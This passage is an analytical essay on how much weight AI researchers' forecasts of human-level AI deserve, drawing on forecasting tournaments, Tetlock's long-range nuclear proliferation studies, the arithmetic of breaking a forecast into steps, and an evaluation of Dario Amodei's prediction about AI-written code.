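Someone who accepts the argument should give no extra weight to a researcher's feeling that human-level AI will arrive in 2035, but the argument is no reason to think that date is wrong. Kahneman and Klein accept that unskilled intuitions can be correct.

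### Lasting skill at forecasting politics

Perhaps psychologists ask too much of intuition, since they have been too pessimistic about forecasting before. Kahneman and Klein wrote of long-term political forecasting that "the task is simply impossible". They argued that if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would have been very different, but nobody could say how. Their evidence was Philip Tetlock's early research on political experts.

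In 2011, a research agency of the US intelligence services began a forecasting tournament. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analysed the forecasts of 743 of these volunteers on 199 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device within three months. The volunteers' average Brier score was 0.30, on a version of the scale that runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). Giving every possible answer the same probability would have scored 0.53.

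Some participants were consistently better than others. After the first 25 questions had closed, Mellers and colleagues identified the 100 most accurate and the 100 least accurate forecasters. Over the remaining questions, which spanned most of two years, the two groups stayed about half a standard deviation apart. If luck had caused the early gap, the gap would have disappeared.

The project also gave the top 2% of forecasters each year the title of superforecaster. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, about 70% of them kept the title the following year, compared with about 2% expected by chance. The project put superforecasters in elite teams, which may explain part of their lasting success, since teamwork improved the accuracy of ordinary participants too.

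These results show that people can forecast political events with skill, but mostly over less than a year. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average and never for more than 418. The project also recalculated participants' scores whenever a question closed, which gave them the feedback that the sceptic considers necessary. AI Impacts quotes Tetlock's view that experts' accuracy in his earlier research "declined toward chance five years out".

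The tournament is still evidence against a cruder version of the argument, that people need years of feedback before they can forecast at all. The better forecasters were already ahead after only about 15 questions each, so they must have brought some of their ability with them. An hour of training in probabilistic reasoning also helped. Forecasters who deliberated longer and updated their forecasts more often were more accurate, so the better ones weren't relying on quick intuition.

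### Forecasts for 25 years ahead

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) tested much longer forecasts in a small study, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They scored predictions that 13 people had made in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Participants estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Participants spent about a minute on each country.

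| Topic | Specialists' average Brier score | Other participants' average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes and secessions | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation did clearly better than the other participants, who were well-educated generalists. They also beat a formula based on the actual rate at which countries later acquired nuclear weapons. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage over generalists. In a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, the proliferation specialists' lead grew with the length of the forecast. When one country acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years and another did not, proliferation specialists had given the first a higher probability about 97% of the time and generalists 89%.

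None of these specialists could have practised 25-year forecasts with feedback, so people can sometimes forecast far ahead without such practice. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the proliferation specialists' knowledge consisted of answers to a few questions about a country: whether it has an active weapons programme, whether it sees a threat to its existence, and whether alliances could reassure it or sanctions or military strikes could stop it. These causes change slowly, and a specialist who knows the answers can reason about the next 25 years as well as the next five.

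The evidence is thin, though. The study included only 15 proliferation specialists across both years, and only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) went nuclear. Tetlock and colleagues chose questions about things that rarely change, to give forecasters a fair chance, and 65% of all forecasts were zero. But they note that the specialists kept their lead when the comparison covered only the countries that did go nuclear, so easy cases such as Sweden don't explain all of that lead.

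The result carries over poorly to forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. Of the specialists' 0.023-point advantage (0.057 − 0.034), 0.022 came from telling risky countries from safe ones and only 0.001 from better calibration. A forecast of human-level AI concerns a single event, so there are no cases to tell apart. The causes of AI progress are also less stable, since training methods have changed several times in the last decade.

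Tetlock and colleagues did ask about one event that, like human-level AI, had no precedents to count, the use of nuclear weapons in combat after 1945. In 1997, proliferation specialists gave it an 11% chance within 25 years, and the others gave it 18%. The specialists scored better because no such attack happened, but this was only one outcome, and an attack would have reversed the ranking. For the next century, the specialists said 40% and the others 42%, so the specialists' knowledge did not lead them to a different long-range view.

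### Building a long forecast from short ones

Researchers may be able to get around the lack of long-range feedback by dividing a long forecast into judgments they have practised. AI Impacts reports that superforecasters often split a question into parts, look up how often similar things have happened, and adjust from there. A researcher could likewise list the problems between current AI and human-level AI, then estimate each one separately.

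Small errors in estimating individual steps can compound into a large error in the overall forecast. Suppose human-level AI by 2035 requires five independent advances, and a researcher gives each an 80% chance of arriving in time. The chance of all five is 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%. If the right figure for each is 90%, the chance is 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%. An error of 10 percentage points in each step, which few researchers would notice, is enough to move the forecast from below 50% to above it.

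The assumption of independence matters even more. One breakthrough might solve several of the problems at once, or a shortage of chips might delay all of them. If the five advances always succeed or fail together, the chance of all five is 80%. If no two of them can fail together, the chance is zero, because the five 20% chances of failure add up to 100%. So five estimates of 80% are compatible with any overall chance from 0% to 80%, and the researcher's experience with single problems may not help narrow that range.

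Lists of steps also tend to leave out alternative routes. If a second, independent route to human-level AI also has a 33% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.67² ≈ 55%. A list may also omit a necessary step. When Karpathy worked on an early web-agent project, nobody foresaw that it would need large language models.

Dividing a forecast into steps works better when the errors are random. Suppose five problems must be solved in sequence, and a researcher estimates two years for each, typically erring by one year in either direction. The total is ten years, with a typical error of √5 ≈ 2.2 years. That is 22% of the total, compared with 50% for each step, because some of the errors cancel out. But if the researcher underestimates every step by a third for the same reason, nothing cancels out, and the work takes fifteen years instead of ten.

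People also make mistakes when they extend their own short-range forecasts. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance within five years, and thinks the risk is constant, should give it a 1 − 0.8² = 36% chance within ten years and 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% within 25. In the study by Tetlock and colleagues, most participants who gave a five-year chance of 10% or more gave figures for longer periods that were too low by this formula. They seem to have stayed too close to their first number. The formula may be wrong for AI, where the yearly chance probably rises, but a researcher who relies on intuition is unlikely to calculate the effect of a rising chance correctly either.

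Steps also differ in how much practice a researcher has with them. A researcher who has scaled up 30 training methods can say something useful about whether a new one will survive a tenfold increase in compute. The forecast "AI will learn from experience as employees do by 2031" covers a shorter period than a date for human-level AI, but researchers are no more familiar with that kind of question. Dividing the question therefore gives their practised judgment a real but limited role, since they still have no practice at choosing the steps.

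A breakdown also lets other people see where they disagree. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two forecasters who in 1997 both give an 18% chance of a nuclear-armed North Korea in ten years. One thinks the regime has a 20% chance of surviving and, if it does, a 90% chance of getting the bomb. The other reverses the two figures. Although their forecasts are the same, news about the regime's stability should change them very differently.

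### Reasoning from explicit models

Researchers may have good grounds other than intuition for predicting a date. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave such grounds at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He said that he and several colleagues had measured how models improved with more computation and data when a training run cost $1,000 to $10,000, and had predicted that the trend would hold for runs costing up to $10 billion (transcript of *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He expected the same trends to produce models as intelligent as Nobel prize winners in many fields within two to four years, and he put his confidence at 70% to 80%.

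The sceptic's argument doesn't apply to this reasoning, which isn't presented as recognition. We can instead ask whether the trend is real, whether it will continue, and what level of it corresponds to a Nobel prize winner. Outsiders can check the trend using published data. The link to Nobel prize winners is much weaker, because scaling laws predict a model's loss far better than its abilities. A researcher who started with a formula may fall back on intuition to make that link.

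Experience could still help someone choose the right model of AI progress. Amodei's group was early to believe in scaling, and that belief has served them well. But he recalled that many people inside and outside OpenAI, where he then worked, did not share it. Many of them had trained models too, so experience alone did not show who would be right.

Sarma and colleagues similarly observe that people today with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when human-level AI will arrive. They recommend that independent institutions test the influential forecasting models based on computing power as rigorously as climate models are tested, by challenging the assumptions, varying the inputs and comparing the predictions with events. A model that passed such tests would deserve weight whether or not its author had experience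 training neural networks.

### What people inside AI companies know

Staff at leading AI companies see unreleased models, unpublished experiments and plans for the next training run. This is a good reason to listen to them about the near future, but it matters less for longer forecasts. If they see each model six months early, outsiders are six months behind, which is a much larger handicap in a forecast for next year than in one for 2045. The advantage lasts longer if insiders learn something that changes the whole trend, such as how much AI is speeding up their own research.

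Secret information doesn't guarantee better forecasts, even in the short term. AI Impacts reports that in the intelligence agency's tournament, the Good Judgment Project's combined forecasts were 25% to 30% more accurate than those of a prediction market of professional analysts with access to classified material. Good method apparently made up for the volunteers' lack of classified information. AI companies' secrets may be more valuable, since they concern the systems that people want to forecast.

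At the same event, Amodei made a short-term forecast that gives some idea of how well an insider can predict AI progress. He thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He didn't name a company or industry. Fortune (2025) took him to mean all the code that anybody produces, but he later defended his prediction by pointing to Anthropic and some companies it works with, so the forecast should be judged separately under each reading.

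The reading that covers only Anthropic is the easier one to check:

| Date | Months after the forecast | AI's share of code | Source and scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 7 | About 50% | An outside estimate for all code merged at Anthropic |
| October 2025 | 7 | About 90% | The same estimate, for a minority of Anthropic's teams |
| January 2026 | Nearly 11 | "Pretty much 100%" | An Anthropic engineer's remark about the company |
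| September 2026 | 18 | Over 90% | Anthropic's own figure for its code contributions |

The October estimates come from *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research that drew on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic's staff. The January remark is from a post on X by Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding product, quoted in Fortune (2026). The September figure appeared in documents Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Ducellier (2026) reported on these documents in October, in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*.

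Redwood Research estimates that Anthropic reached 90% between 7 and 18 months after Amodei's forecast, which would mean it missed his six-month deadline. It also suggests that his words implied about a 65% chance of meeting that deadline. A miss would then give a Brier score of 0.65² ≈ 0.42, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. On this estimate, Amodei was too early even though the question was about his own company and he had about as much inside knowledge as anyone could have.

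But Amodei was right about the direction, and a sceptic who thought in March 2025 that Anthropic was ten years from this point would have been much further off. Redwood Research's writer had expected the forecast to fail, but hadn't recorded exact probabilities at the time. With only one forecast, and no recorded forecasts from outsiders to compare it with, we can't tell whether inside knowledge made Amodei more accurate.

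The wider reading of the forecast is that AI would be writing 90% of all code by September 2025. Anthropic's figures can't confirm that this had happened by then or has happened since, because its engineers build the models they use, get them first, and have more reason than most programmers to rely on them. Redwood Research thinks the forecast was substantially less accurate if it covers all professional software engineering.

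The share of code written by AI is also a loose measure because it depends on which code is counted. Redwood Research thought that Anthropic's share in October 2025 would have been closer to 90% if it had included scripts that people run once and throw away. AI makes such code easy to produce, so AI's share of the code can rise much faster than the amount of useful work engineers get done.

### Superforecasters lack the same feedback

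The sceptic's argument against trusting researchers' dates also applies to relying on superforecasters instead. Superforecasters earned their title on questions with horizons of a few weeks to several months, according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021). AI Impacts notes that they were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary participants were 100 days ahead, which is impressive but is little evidence of accuracy 20 years ahead. Like researchers, they have not practised predicting when human-level AI will arrive and learned from the results.

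Superforecasters have habits that should help however far ahead they are forecasting, such as checking base rates and stating their uncertainty as exact probabilities, but researchers know more about how the technology works. The conditions for skilled intuition don't favour either group. Their scores on AI questions so far don't settle whose judgment is better either, because each group has outscored the other on some questions.

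Old forecasts mostly can't show which kind of forecaster does better over decades, and Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains why. Many old forecasts are so vague that nobody can say whether they came true, and a study the foundation commissioned to score long-range forecasts was difficult to learn from.

A better test is due in 2030, when the Forecasting Research Institute will score more questions from its 2022 tournament. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level AI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.91, or about 1.1 to 1, which is very little evidence about which group to trust on later dates.

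### Who joins AI companies, and what they stand to gain

People who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to work on it. Suppose that of 100 researchers, 50 expect it within ten years and 50 expect it later. If 30 of the first group and 10 of the second join AI companies, three-quarters of the companies' researchers will expect it within ten years, compared with a third of those who stay outside. The companies' researchers would seem to have inside knowledge, even though none of them had learned anything by joining.

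Anthropic's founding is an example of this kind of sorting. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that its founders came from a group at OpenAI that was among the first to believe in scaling. When they agree that progress will be fast, their agreement partly reflects how the group formed, so it is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of people who reached that view separately. They may still be right, as they largely were about scaling.

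The interviews by Field and colleagues couldn't show whether company researchers differ from academics because of self-selection or better information. A survey could separate the two by asking people for their forecast dates before they join a company and again a year later. If inside knowledge drives the difference, new staff should move towards their colleagues' dates. That shift would still be imperfect evidence, since they might just be conforming.

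Companies also gain when investors and customers expect rapid progress. Anthropic published its 90% figure while it was preparing to sell shares to the public (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the company's business plan centers on AI that improves AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals without such AI. If that plan depends on fast progress, management's prediction of fast progress is weaker evidence than the same prediction from someone with nothing to sell.

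The code forecast offers direct evidence that such interests may matter. In autumn 2025 Amodei told another chief executive, Marc Benioff, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the company's code, Amodei said it held on many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research notes that Amodei had an incentive to suggest that he had been right and that AI was advancing quickly, and that he never clearly corrected his first statement. It recommends trusting the company's precise written claims more than its leaders' offhand ones. But the incentive doesn't prove why Amodei said what he did, and he may have had only a vague idea of the number.

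Specialists don't always exaggerate their field's importance more than generalists do. Tetlock and colleagues expected nuclear proliferation experts to overstate the danger of new nuclear powers, because that danger makes their work valuable. The experts did overstate it, but less than generalists did. When experts gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. These experts answered anonymously and had no shares to sell. Anonymous forecasts from AI company staff, scored when they come due, would be a fairer test of what researchers know than their chief executives' speeches.
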